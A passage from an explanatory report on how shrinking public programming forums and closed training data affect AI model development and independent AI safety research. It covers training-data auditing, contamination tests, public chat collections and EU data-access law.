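The experiment can't settle the question for programming, because none of the ten general tests involves code. Republication may also help less with programming. Fan and colleagues still found passages that matched Stack Exchange among the permitted pages, but most were references to other websites, not copies of answers. The models were also small, and the researchers leave open whether the gap would grow with model size or further opt-outs.

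### What developers can use instead

**Documentation and source code** are available from the day a library comes out. In *LibEvoBench*, adding a description of the missing function raised scores by 10 to 20 points, though some of that gain came from clarifying what the missing call should do. Stating the library version hardly helped. A model also has to look this material up, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used its web search tool in 16,444 PyTorch tasks.

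Manuals have gaps too. PyTorch's `torch.Size` was in the library from its earliest releases but didn't appear in the official documentation until July 2024. Source code is more complete, and AI developers can turn it into training exercises. *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026) maps how the parts of a codebase connect and generates exercises from the map. Training on several kinds of exercise improved a model's work with code it hadn't seen. But manuals and exercises are unlikely to cover problems that the library's developers didn't foresee, and questions from confused users used to help with those.

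**Practice with machine-checked answers** needs no human answers. The model writes a program, a computer runs it against tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *StepCoder* (2024), an early example, used feedback from running the code to raise the share of tests a model passed. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) shows that the choice of problems matters. It compared two sets of mathematics problems with known answers, and performance on one of them fell sharply after 300 training steps.

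This method can produce new knowledge, since a model can try out a library that nobody has discussed. But it teaches only what the tests measure. Tests rarely check whether code is safe or easy to maintain, and human commenters often discussed both.

**Synthetic text** is text that a model writes for training. It made up 40% of the training mix for Microsoft's Phi-4, according to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). Mixes with more synthetic text did marginally better overall in trials, but the developers kept web pages, books and forum posts because these improved the model's knowledge of facts. Much synthetic text starts from human writing. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), for example, a model rephrases existing collections, including web pages. Rephrasing can make an old explanation clearer, but it can't add information about a bug that nobody has written down.

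**Licensed data** on programming now consists mostly of old posts. Stack Overflow advertises more than 58 million questions and answers and continuous access to new ones, but it receives fewer than 1,000 new questions a month, which is very little to train on.

**Interaction logs** most closely match what has disappeared. When a programmer asks an assistant about an error, tries its code, and comes back with a different error, the provider gets the question and a sign that the first answer failed. Fono and colleagues suggest that a company could search past conversations for signs of dissatisfaction or uncertainty to find gaps in its model's knowledge. But logs lack corrections from other experts, and a user who gets working code may leave without noticing that it is unsafe. Outsiders can't measure how much logs improve models, because they have neither the logs nor models trained with and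 without them to compare.

Companies also have private code. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* describes how Meta trained InCoder further on tens of millions of its own files, a few billion lines of code. Meta used only files that its programmers had changed in the previous two years, to keep the training data current.

### Models improved anyway

AI models kept getting better at programming through 2026 while public questions almost vanished. They improved even on software functions that change, where the lack of new answers should hurt most. On the changing functions in *LibEvoBench*, GPT-4.1 scored 71.7 and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 86.1. The gap between scores on stable and changing functions fell from 12.6 points to 6.2. However, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 did no better than GPT-4.1 on changing functions, and some of the later jump probably came from more recent training data.

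Models kept improving for several years without a steady supply of new public questions, which refutes the strong version of the worry, that they would stop improving once people stopped posting. Large developers evidently found enough other material, or better ways to use what they had.

The old posts may still be useful to models, since all of these models could learn from them. The models' remaining weakness on recent changes suggests that they would be better if programmers had kept asking questions in public, though we don't know by how much. The shortage of new posts hardly matters while most working software dates from before 2023, but it could matter more in 2030, when the archive will be older, unless the substitutes also improve.

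### Who can get the substitutes

The companies with the best models have access to every substitute. Other developers do not.

| Substitute | What it can't easily supply | Who can get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation and source code | Problems the authors didn't foresee | Anyone, if the software is open |
| Machine-checked practice | Whatever the tests don't measure | Anyone with enough computing power |
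| Synthetic text | New facts about software | Anyone with a capable model and enough computing power |
| Licensed data | New questions, now that few people post them | Companies that can pay |
| Interaction logs | Correction by other experts | The provider of a widely used assistant |

Academics and builders of open models can do a good deal with the first three rows. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an 8-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. In tests, small models trained on it did better than those trained on earlier openly licensed collections, and nearly as well as those trained on OSCAR, which isn't limited to such text. The Skywork team published its recipe for machine-checked practice, so others who can afford the computers can copy the method.

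A project that publishes its training corpus couldn't use some licensed data even if it had the money. Reddit's contract with Google, for example, forbids passing the text on, so a project under the same terms would have to leave the text out or stop publishing its corpus. Marin's 8-billion-parameter model, which trained on nearly 13 trillion tokens, relied on public collections such as Nemotron-CC and StarCoder Data, and Marin added new ones during training as other groups released them. Marin would therefore also lack recent discussion if those groups couldn't collect it.

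Open developers also tend to have stronger reasons to respect robots.txt and the pledge on Stack Exchange's dumps, since anyone can inspect what they used. A company with a secret corpus faces less scrutiny, and if it loses access to a site, it may be able to use its own users' questions instead.

Those logs give large providers an advantage that can grow. When a new library comes out, the company behind a popular assistant can see which parts confuse people and improve its next model on those parts, which gives programmers another reason to use the assistant. A university group has only the manual, the source code and the few questions people still post publicly.

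## What independent safety researchers and auditors lose

Independent safety research is the study of AI risks and failures by people the developer neither employs nor controls. Like the builders of open models, these researchers have no interaction logs of their own and depend on what others publish. They use the public record to inspect training data, test models on unfamiliar problems, watch how people use chatbots and track what programmers ask about AI. Some of this work has become much harder, though not always because forums have closed.

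### Searching a training corpus

In 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public index of billions of online images and their captions. Developers had used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. The researchers found 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

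They did this without looking at the images. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they mainly used tools such as PhotoDNA, which calculates a fingerprint from an image and compares it with those of known abuse material. They reported the matches to child protection organizations in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian one confirmed them where it could.

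Fortune (2023) reported that until the search, anti-abuse researchers had thought some image generators produced child sexual abuse images only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and harmless photos of children. LAION took the dataset down and later restored it with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024).

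Fewer than one image in a million was suspect, so nobody would have found the problem by browsing. Outsiders could search for it because LAION had published the whole index. A company with a secret image collection can run the same software, but the public has to trust its report of the result. Openness also had a drawback. LAION's index holds links, not images, and the Observatory warns that a dataset with no central host is hard to clean or to stop from spreading.

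The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes all the text its OLMo models learned from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that links a model's reply to this corpus of 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. The average reply in the paper's test had 458 tokens, which contain about 105,000 possible runs of consecutive tokens, too many to compare with the whole corpus one by one. The tool therefore uses an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Because the index is sorted, a program can look up a run by repeatedly halving the part left to search, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion tokens.

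For each position in the reply, the tool finds the longest run of text that starts there and also occurs in the corpus. It discards runs that lie inside longer ones and keeps the most unusual, up to about one for every 20 tokens. Then it retrieves up to ten documents for each run and lists the most relevant first. The search takes about 4.5 seconds.

In one example, an OLMo model solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the tool found one step of the calculation word for word in the training data. An auditor can open the matching document and check whether it contains the problem. The match alone doesn't prove that the model had seen the problem, since many problems need the same step. The tool's developers also warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused the reply.

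*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool to compare an OLMo model's moral reasoning in several languages with its training data. Little of the text matched in any language. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its final decision. Copying is therefore unlikely to explain why the model's judgements differ between languages.

Exact matching works less well for code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on snippets with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a 100-point measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Each new name breaks a match into shorter pieces that also occur in many other documents. If a model reproduced Lundblad's byte-count function with different variable names, an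 auditor could easily miss the source.

OLMoTrace's greater limitation is that it needs the full training data, which the companies behind the most capable models keep secret. Han and colleagues date the last generation of transparent models to just before leading developers began keeping training data secret. Even if Stack Overflow removed every restriction, outsiders couldn't search a closed model's training data. Gated dumps and blocked crawlers do more harm to open corpora, because they reduce the amount of recent material that outsiders can inspect.

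### Questions that nobody has answered

A test is misleading if the model has already seen the answers, a problem called contamination. One way to avoid it is to ask questions that have no known answer. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) selected 500 such questions from about 3 million unanswered ones that they downloaded from 80 Stack Exchange sites through the API.

A question had to be at least two years old and have no answers. It also had to meet its site's minimums for views (200 to 2,000) and net upvotes (5 to 75). These rules and a few others left 33,916 questions. GPT-4o then tried to answer each one, and a stronger reasoning model estimated whether the answer was right and whether an expert could solve the problem. Removing questions that seemed too easy or too vague left 7,685. Human reviewers chose the final 500, most of them about science and mathematics.

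In August 2025, the best model's answers passed an automated check on 15% of the questions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is mainly a starting point. The check can rule out bad answers but can't prove an answer right, because there is no answer key. Human experts had confirmed some of the answers that passed. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that someone may have solved a question elsewhere, so a model could still have seen the answer.

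The method depends on people reading and voting on questions they can't answer. A question with 75 upvotes and no answer is probably hard, but one that nobody has read may be easy. As fewer people visit a site, it becomes harder to tell hard questions from unread ones. The two-year rule delays this effect, since a question from September 2026 can't qualify until September 2028. There is no shortage for now, because thousands of questions that passed the automatic filters are still unused. The threat to future tests of this kind comes mostly from people taking their questions elsewhere, rather than from sites restricting access.

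### What a partial search can prove

Most tests do have answers, so auditors search the training corpus for them. Suppose an auditor holds a random fraction *f* of the corpus, and a test question occurs in the whole corpus *k* times. Each copy has a chance of 1 − *f* of being in the part the auditor doesn't have. The chance that all the copies are there is (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of finding at least one is

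1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

| Share of the corpus the auditor holds | Question occurs once | Question occurs 5 times | Question occurs 20 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An auditor with 30% of the corpus will probably find a question that occurs five times but will usually miss one that occurs once. An unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence that a rare item is absent. If the auditor initially thought there was a 20% chance that the corpus contained one copy, finding nothing should lower that estimate only to about 15%. If the 20% estimate was for five copies, it should fall to 4%.

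Paraphrasing makes detection even harder. If the auditor can't recognize half of the copies because they are paraphrased, *f* in the formula falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and the chance of finding a question with five copies drops from 83% to 56%.

A random sample is much better for measuring how common a problem is. If 50 of a test's 500 questions each occur once in the corpus, an auditor with a random 30% of the corpus should find about 15 of them. Dividing by 0.3 gives an estimate of 50, give or take about 11. A random 1% of LAION-5B would have contained about 32 of the 3,226 suspected images, which would have been enough to reveal the problem, though not to remove the other images.

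All of this assumes the auditor sees a random part of the data, and with closed data that isn't true. An outsider can usually get openly licensed text and public crawls, but not archives licensed to the developer, pages that block public crawlers, or users' chats. Copies of a question also tend to be in the same source. If all five copies are on Reddit, and the developer licensed Reddit's posts but the auditor can't see them, the chance of finding any copy is zero, not 83%.

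With two parts, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*k*<sub>1</sub></sup>(1 − *f*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>*k*<sub>2</sub></sup>, where *f* is the share of each part that the auditor can see and *k* is the number of copies in that part. If the auditor sees none of the second part, *f*<sub>2</sub> is zero and the copies there don't affect the result. The auditor may not even know what share of the corpus is visible, because a developer that keeps its corpus secret may also withhold the corpus's size.

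### Public collections of AI chats

Outsiders can also study the effects of AI use. They can still use Reddit data for this, although they have fewer ways to get it. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) followed posts through 2025, more than two years after Reddit started charging for heavy API use. In communities where people ask for information, the study ruled out a drop in posts of more than 3.4% after ChatGPT's launch. The protest against Reddit's API prices also affected the data. In the summer of 2023, posts in these communities rose about 40% relative to the comparison communities, perhaps because more of the latter had restricted posting.

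Reddit posts show how chatbots affect a community, but researchers need chat transcripts to see what people said to the chatbots. The best-known public collection is WildChat, whose creators gave free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share their conversations anonymously. The first version contained a million conversations (*WildChat*, 2024). *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) also describes LMSYS-Chat-1M, which covers 25 models but records less about each user, and ShareGPT, a smaller collection.

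WildChat lets researchers look for failures that a developer might not report. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with WildChat's 478,498 English transcripts, removed immediate refusals and chats marked as adversarial or explicit, and analysed a random 100,000 of the rest. Anyone can download the same transcripts and check the work. But the transcripts end in May 2024 and come mainly from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are several generations old.

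WildChat's users may also be unusual. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of the personal information people reveal to chatbots, warns that WildChat's collection method may have encouraged people to use the chatbot for sensitive or forbidden tasks. A researcher who uses WildChat to estimate how often people ask for dangerous help could therefore overestimate, and it is hard to tell by how much from public chats alone.

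### What providers publish from their logs

Microsoft's own logs show how unusual WildChat is. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compares WildChat with conversations from April to September 2024 on Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. Tomlinson works at Microsoft Research, and Hicke did the work as an intern there. They used a language model to sort the conversations by purpose. The table gives each purpose's share of conversations at the start and end of the period studied, which was longer for WildChat.

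| Purpose | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking up a simple fact | 62.4% → 49.2% | 32.2% → 16.6% |
| Researching a more complex question | 12.7% → 19.2% | 22.7% → 11.3% |
| Generating text | 6.1% → 11.6% | 22.8% → 55.3% |

WildChat users asked for simple facts much less often than Copilot users did, and they wrote far more text with AI. The two groups' use of AI for complex research moved in opposite directions. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat contains too many "power" users and doesn't represent typical conversations. A newer version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but Hicke and Tomlinson left out everything from September 2024 onwards because automated requests had flooded it.

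An outsider with only WildChat could not have made this comparison. Hicke and Tomlinson published their code and labels for WildChat, but they can't release the Copilot conversations. They reported Copilot results only for groups of more than 200 users, and gave several of those results relative to the first day instead of as actual amounts. Readers have to trust the Copilot sample, its labels and the choice of results.

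A reader might, for example, want to check the model's labels for whether each user had completed a task. Two people who judged a sample of conversations agreed with each other on only 62% of it. The model agreed with one of them on 52% and with the other on 39%. After correcting for how common each label was, Hicke and Tomlinson estimated that the two people would agree with the model on 72% and 81% of all conversations. People who read WildChat conversations that the model had marked as incomplete found that many contained no task, only a message such as "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson report these problems, but nobody outside Microsoft can look for similar ones in the Copilot chats.

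Privacy is a good reason for providers not to publish everything. People tell chatbots about their health, work and families, and removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous. But privacy doesn't explain which totals a company chooses to publish. If a company counted how often its assistant recommended unsafe code and disliked the result, it could withhold the figure, and outsiders might never know it existed.

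On Stack Overflow, one critical comment could warn everyone who read an unsafe answer. An AI assistant may give the same bad advice to a thousand programmers in private chats, and only the provider can see that the mistake is being repeated.

### The OECD's count of AI questions

Governments also use the public record. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs OECD.AI, a website that tracks AI around the world. According to its methodological note, the site uses Stack Overflow's public dataset to count questions with any of more than 60 AI-related tags, such as "neural-network" and "pytorch", and uses votes to rate the quality of posts.

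OECD.AI assigns posts to countries using the location in the author's profile or, if that fails, the email domain. It counts an answer to a question from another country as a flow of knowledge between the two. By June 2022, it could locate only about 25% of posts, and the share was falling. The other 75% may come from a different mix of countries, so the map was a rough guide even before ChatGPT.

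The fall in public questions makes the counts harder to interpret, because programmers in a country may appear to have lost interest in AI when they are asking an AI about it instead.

Restricting access has done less damage here. OECD.AI doesn't train a language model, so the pledge on the data dump shouldn't prevent it from using the files. It could keep updating its charts for years, but they would describe fewer and fewer programmers.

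### The survey of researchers who studied X

The clearest evidence that closing a platform harms research comes from X. In September 2023, seven months after X announced the end of free academic access, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed academics and civil society researchers at Reuters' request. Sheila Dang reported the results for Reuters. The 167 respondents said that 30 projects had been cancelled, 47 had stalled and 27 had moved to another platform. Another 47 were continuing, though some of those researchers expected trouble collecting new data.

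The free tool had given researchers about 10 million tweets a month, and nearly all the researchers Reuters interviewed said they couldn't afford the new prices. Tim Weninger of the University of Notre Dame said his team was "flying blind" as it tried to follow influence campaigns linked to China. Josephine Lukito, who co-wrote the survey, told CJR in a 2023 Q&A that Botometer, a widely used tool for detecting bots on Twitter, had effectively stopped working.

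The survey can't show what share of all research on X was affected. The Coalition emailed its own members and several academic mailing lists, so nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. Researchers who had lost a project had more reason to answer. The Coalition also campaigns for access to data, which may have attracted respondents who share its views. Some projects would have failed anyway, and the survey had no comparison group to show how many.

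These problems make the percentages unreliable, but at least 30 projects ended, unless respondents misreported their own work or counted a shared project twice. Most respondents who had cancelled or paused a study gave the API changes as the reason.

Later accounts of the survey differ slightly. *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API* (Bruns, 2024) includes notes on a conference talk that gave 168 responses and put the share of stalled, cancelled or moved projects at about 60%. According to the notes, over half of the researchers had cancelled projects because they feared a lawsuit from X. In Dang's report, 104 of the 167 respondents named possible legal action as a concern, which does not mean they cancelled projects because of it.

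Bruns adds that the move to other platforms was "not entirely unwelcome", because researchers had studied Twitter more than its number of users justified. Many researchers moved to Reddit, which had just started charging for heavy use of its own API.

A later survey, *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025), found that access was still difficult after the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gave researchers a right to some platform data. It received 180 responses and included interviews with 19 researchers. Most of those who had applied for data had been rejected or were still waiting for an answer. Among those who explained why they had not applied to X, 15 found the application process problematic and only one was not interested in the data. The participants were again volunteers, many of them from groups that work on data access. *The State of Independent Technology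 Research 2025* (Coalition for Independent Technology Research, 2025) also describes blocked data and shrinking funds, but it relies on accounts from the coalition's own members.

Both surveys were about social media. The affected projects included studies of hate speech, child safety and false information, some of which involve AI systems that recommend or remove posts. But neither survey measured how many projects on language model safety had ended.

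### Checking *The Accountability Paradox*

In *The Accountability Paradox*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) argue that platforms are restricting outside access just as they rely more on AI, and that this undermines research on AI safety and alignment. They examined X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta in detail, and scored 19 services on how well they meet the data access rules in Article 40 of the DSA.

X ended its academic programme in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. Reddit sold data to AI companies while making it harder for researchers to get free access. The basic account of lost access is therefore sound, but its details are less reliable.

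Burnat and Davidson estimate that a typical research project on Reddit would cost $12,000 a year, based on 50 million API calls at $0.24 per thousand. But they also list a free allowance of 100 requests a minute, which comes to 52.6 million calls if used nonstop for a year. Researchers who need a lot of data quickly may still have to pay, so the price is a barrier for some projects of this size but not all.

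To show that restrictions follow AI launches, the paper lists eight pairs of events and dates the two events in each pair less than six months apart. Two of the eight events listed as restrictions are new research programmes, from X in 2021 and TikTok in 2023. A third is TikTok's lack of a research API in 2019, which was not a change. The paper puts the end of free access to X's data less than three months from the release of X's chatbot, Grok, but free access ended in February 2023 and Grok came out that November. It also dates the announcement of CrowdTangle's closure to 2023, while Mimizuka and colleagues date it to 2024.

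Even with correct dates, the list would be weak evidence. Large platforms release AI features so often that almost any decision they make will fall within six months of a launch. Burnat and Davidson would need to show that restrictions are more common after AI launches than at other times.

They also misread Article 40 of the DSA. The table compares their labels for eight of its paragraphs with the text in *Art. 40 DSA*, a copy from the law firm Hannes Snellman. The official version from the Council of the EU has the same wording for paragraph 12.

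| Paragraph | Burnat and Davidson's label | What the paragraph covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40(1) | Independent researcher access | Regulators' access to data for checking compliance |
| 40(2) | Systemic risk assessment data | Limits on how regulators may use that data |
| 40(4) | No commercial use restrictions | Access for approved ("vetted") researchers when a regulator requests it |
| 40(5) | Secure access environment | A platform's right to ask for changes to a request |
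| 40(6) | Historical data requirements | What the platform must offer instead, and how the regulator decides |
| 40(7) | Real-time data feeds | Suitable interfaces, such as databases or APIs |
| 40(8) | Transparent application process | Conditions that researchers must meet to be approved |
| 40(12) | Data access costs | Researchers' access to public data without undue delay, in real time where possible |

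Only the label for 40(8) comes close. Burnat and Davidson rate all four platforms as compliant with 40(5), which gives platforms a right and requires nothing of them. Article 40(2) doesn't explicitly mention measures of how algorithms amplify posts, though they write that it does. Reddit belongs in the comparison only as a platform outside the law. The European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* describes these duties as applying to very large platforms and search engines, and Burnat and Davidson note that Reddit isn't one of those the EU has designated.

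The paper's average compliance score of 32% for social media is not a reliable measure of whether companies obey the law. The paper is more careful with its finding that Reddit approved about 34% of research applications. It draws the cases from public accounts and calls the result only indicative.

The claim that restricting access to platforms such as Reddit and X undermines alignment research is not backed by any measurement. The argument is that training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback depend on how people react to AI in real life. But developers usually get this feedback from people they pay or from users of their own products. Constitutional AI, the other example given, relies largely on feedback from a model. Neither method requires access to Reddit or X.

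### Safety research that doesn't need forums

No study seems to have measured how the closing of forums and platform data has affected AI safety research itself. A study could compare projects that depended on this data with similar projects that didn't, before and after 2023. Until someone does this, the surveys of social media researchers are only indirect evidence.

The effect is likely to be smaller than in social media research, because many safety researchers need access to a model more than to a forum. Some give models dangerous or misleading instructions to see what they do. Others work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of that field, covers OLMoTrace, which needs the training text. But researchers studying how a model represents a lie or a goal mostly need its parameters, and public access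 to Stack Overflow can't provide those for a closed model.

Studies of the forums themselves have also continued. *Large-Scale Analysis of Discussions by CS Educators Across the Stack Exchange Network* (2026) used the data dump and the API to study 79.9 million posts on 169 sites. It used the API because the dump's file of posts doesn't show which accounts on different sites belong to the same person. Han and colleagues' September 2026 study used a January 2026 snapshot of Stack Overflow with 60.4 million posts, so the login page and the pledge did not prevent recent work.

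Liu's November 2026 study of AI vocabulary shows why the old dumps are still valuable. Liu worried that editors might have removed AI-sounding words before the April 2024 dump, which would have hidden some of the change. A comparison with an Internet Archive copy from September 2023 showed that fewer than one answer in 150 had changed length and that the number of marker words had hardly changed. That check doesn't require anyone's permission, but both copies are older than the login page.

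The harm to safety research is therefore probably real but uneven. It is greatest for people who study how AI fails in everyday use, because users' conversations with AI are in private logs and the public collections are old and unrepresentative. Developers' secrecy hinders people who inspect training data much more than anything Stack Overflow or Reddit has done. People who write new tests still have a large stock of old questions, though it will become less useful as models learn from it.

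The studies that used archived dumps don't contradict this, because they examined what programmers posted. Even a complete dump from 2026 would not show what the programmers who left have since asked an AI, or how often its answers were unsafe.

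## Ways to keep the record open for oversight

Researchers who lost access to Reddit or X, or who never had access to ChatGPT's logs, have mostly depended on those companies' goodwill for data. In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) now gives researchers a legal right to some of this data. But the right doesn't yet apply to Reddit or ChatGPT, and it doesn't cover Stack Overflow at all.

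### Which services EU law covers

Article 40 applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and the games platform Roblox on 31 August 2026, and they have until January 2027 to comply, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Article 40 did not yet apply to Reddit when Burnat and Davidson assessed the platform.

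| Service | Status in December 2026 | What researchers can request from January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | Designated as a very large platform | Public posts, and internal data if a regulator approves |
| ChatGPT | Designated as a very large search engine | Public data, and internal data about search if a regulator approves; access to ordinary chats is unsettled |
| Stack Overflow | Not designated | Nothing under Article 40 |

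Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* (July 2025) lists the designated companies, and Stack Overflow's owner is not among them. The site was not among the August 2026 additions either. The threshold for designation is based on current visitors, so a site that is losing visitors is unlikely to reach it, however valuable its archive.

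ChatGPT's designation is based on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that many conversations never involve a web search, but they think ordinary chats might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The Commission hasn't settled this, and Snapchat's designation covers its social network but not its messages. If the Commission treats ChatGPT the same way, researchers will still lack access to most programming questions.

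### Public posts and internal records

Article 40(12) lets researchers ask the platform for data that anyone can already see on its site. Article 40(4) lets them get internal data, but a national regulator must first approve them as "vetted researchers".

A university team that wants to know how often ChatGPT recommends unsafe code needs the second route, because the chats are private. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, sets out some of the conditions. The team must need the specific data and dates it requests, study a systemic risk in the EU, and publish its results free of charge. It must also be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. Coimisiún na Meán decides on requests to all the platforms established in Ireland, which is where most of them are.

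If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a formal request. According to Mondaq, the company can challenge the request in court or ask for changes, and mediation may follow. The team gets the data only after that, and can lose access if it breaks the terms.

The research topic can also be an obstacle. The law's systemic risks include illegal content and threats to elections, public security, health and fundamental rights. Unsafe code might count as a threat to public security if it reached important systems. A study of which functions in a new library confuse beginners would be hard to fit into any of these categories.

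The second route opened in October 2025, after the Commission published detailed rules, known as a delegated act, that July. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act data access under Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the act covers data formats, documentation, and what platforms must publish to help researchers apply. Researchers often don't know which internal records exist, so the platforms' data catalogues are important. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, who called the catalogues superficial so far.

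Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by the time of Weller's talk in mid-September. Twelve days before the talk, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries, but AlgorithmWatch itself describes only a request.

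Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague applied for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election on the day the application portal opened. They waited about 80 working days for a rejection. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) write in *If at first you don't succeed* that they failed five of the seven conditions. They hadn't proved that they were researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. They blame themselves for applying before the regulators had published much guidance, and advise others to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

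They also point out that a team that gets internal data can't pass it to anyone else, so other researchers can't check the results. Better paperwork won't solve this. Readers would be in much the same position as with Microsoft's study of its Copilot logs, except that the people doing the counting wouldn't work for the company.

### What enforcement has achieved

The public route has been in force since 2023, and the Commission has enforced it once. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the DSA, including €40 million for failures in researcher access. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the decision in detail. For five months after the duty began, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it approved 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled applications part-time. Marsh and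 Seiling both work for organizations that want more access, but these details come from the Commission's decision.

The Commission also decided that researchers using the public route don't have to pay, belong to an institution or live in the EU. It held that a platform can't use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from scraping public pages. That interpretation should also help researchers who study Reddit, once Reddit's duties begin.

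X has promised to comply. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for free access, faster decisions and new terms on scraping, and gave the company six months to carry it out. The board of national regulators had considered the plan insufficient (European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X is also trying to overturn the fine, with the US government's support (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

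Even researchers who get access may not get complete data. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes an audit in which researchers set up controlled accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections and saved everything Instagram and TikTok showed them. They then requested the same posts through the platforms' official research tools. Meta's tool left out 49.35% of the Instagram posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules.

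The tools also passed on only 32 of the 186 fields that a web browser receives for each TikTok post. The missing fields included labels for AI-made content, which a researcher would need to separate human posts from machine-made ones.

Bekavac and Palmieri could detect these gaps only because they had their own copy for comparison. X's promise only removes the ban on scraping from its terms. X can still block scrapers by technical means, so others may not be able to make such copies.

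Platforms object mainly on privacy grounds. After the Commission preliminarily found TikTok and Meta in breach of their duties to researchers in October 2025, TikTok argued that looser data safeguards could conflict with EU privacy law (Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). That concern is reasonable for internal records but much weaker for X's public posts, since X was selling equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

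### Summaries of training data

Unlike Article 40, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the Commission. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission couldn't penalize anyone for a missing or poor summary until August 2026, so compliance in the first year depended mostly on developers' willingness.

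Developers use the template to name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains they scraped most heavily. For large companies, the list covers the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Developers also state whether they used licensed data, synthetic data or conversations with their users. A general description of licensed data is usually enough.

Whether readers can trace text to Stack Overflow therefore depends on how the developer got it. If a crawler collected it, stackoverflow.com should be on the list of domains, but if it came through a paid API, readers may learn only that the developer licensed some text. Either way, an auditor can't look up a particular post, count its copies, or check whether a test question was in the corpus. Developers also give the total size only in very wide bands, so the auditor can't work out what share of the corpus is visible.

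California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a similar "high-level summary". It covers the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, when the data was collected, and whether it includes copyrighted, purchased or personal material. OpenAI and Anthropic responded with short statements about broad categories of data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets. The Swiss universities behind the open model Apertus went much further than these companies, publishing an EU summary and releasing the means to rebuild the model's training data.

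These laws are most useful for catching a false denial. For example, a company that claims not to train on users' chats has to repeat that claim in a document that regulators can check. An open corpus is far better for contamination tests.

### Signals that separate training from archiving

Many sites block archives only because robots.txt gives them no good way to refuse AI training alone. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, set up a working group in 2025 to fix this. Under its draft, a forum could use these lines:

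```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

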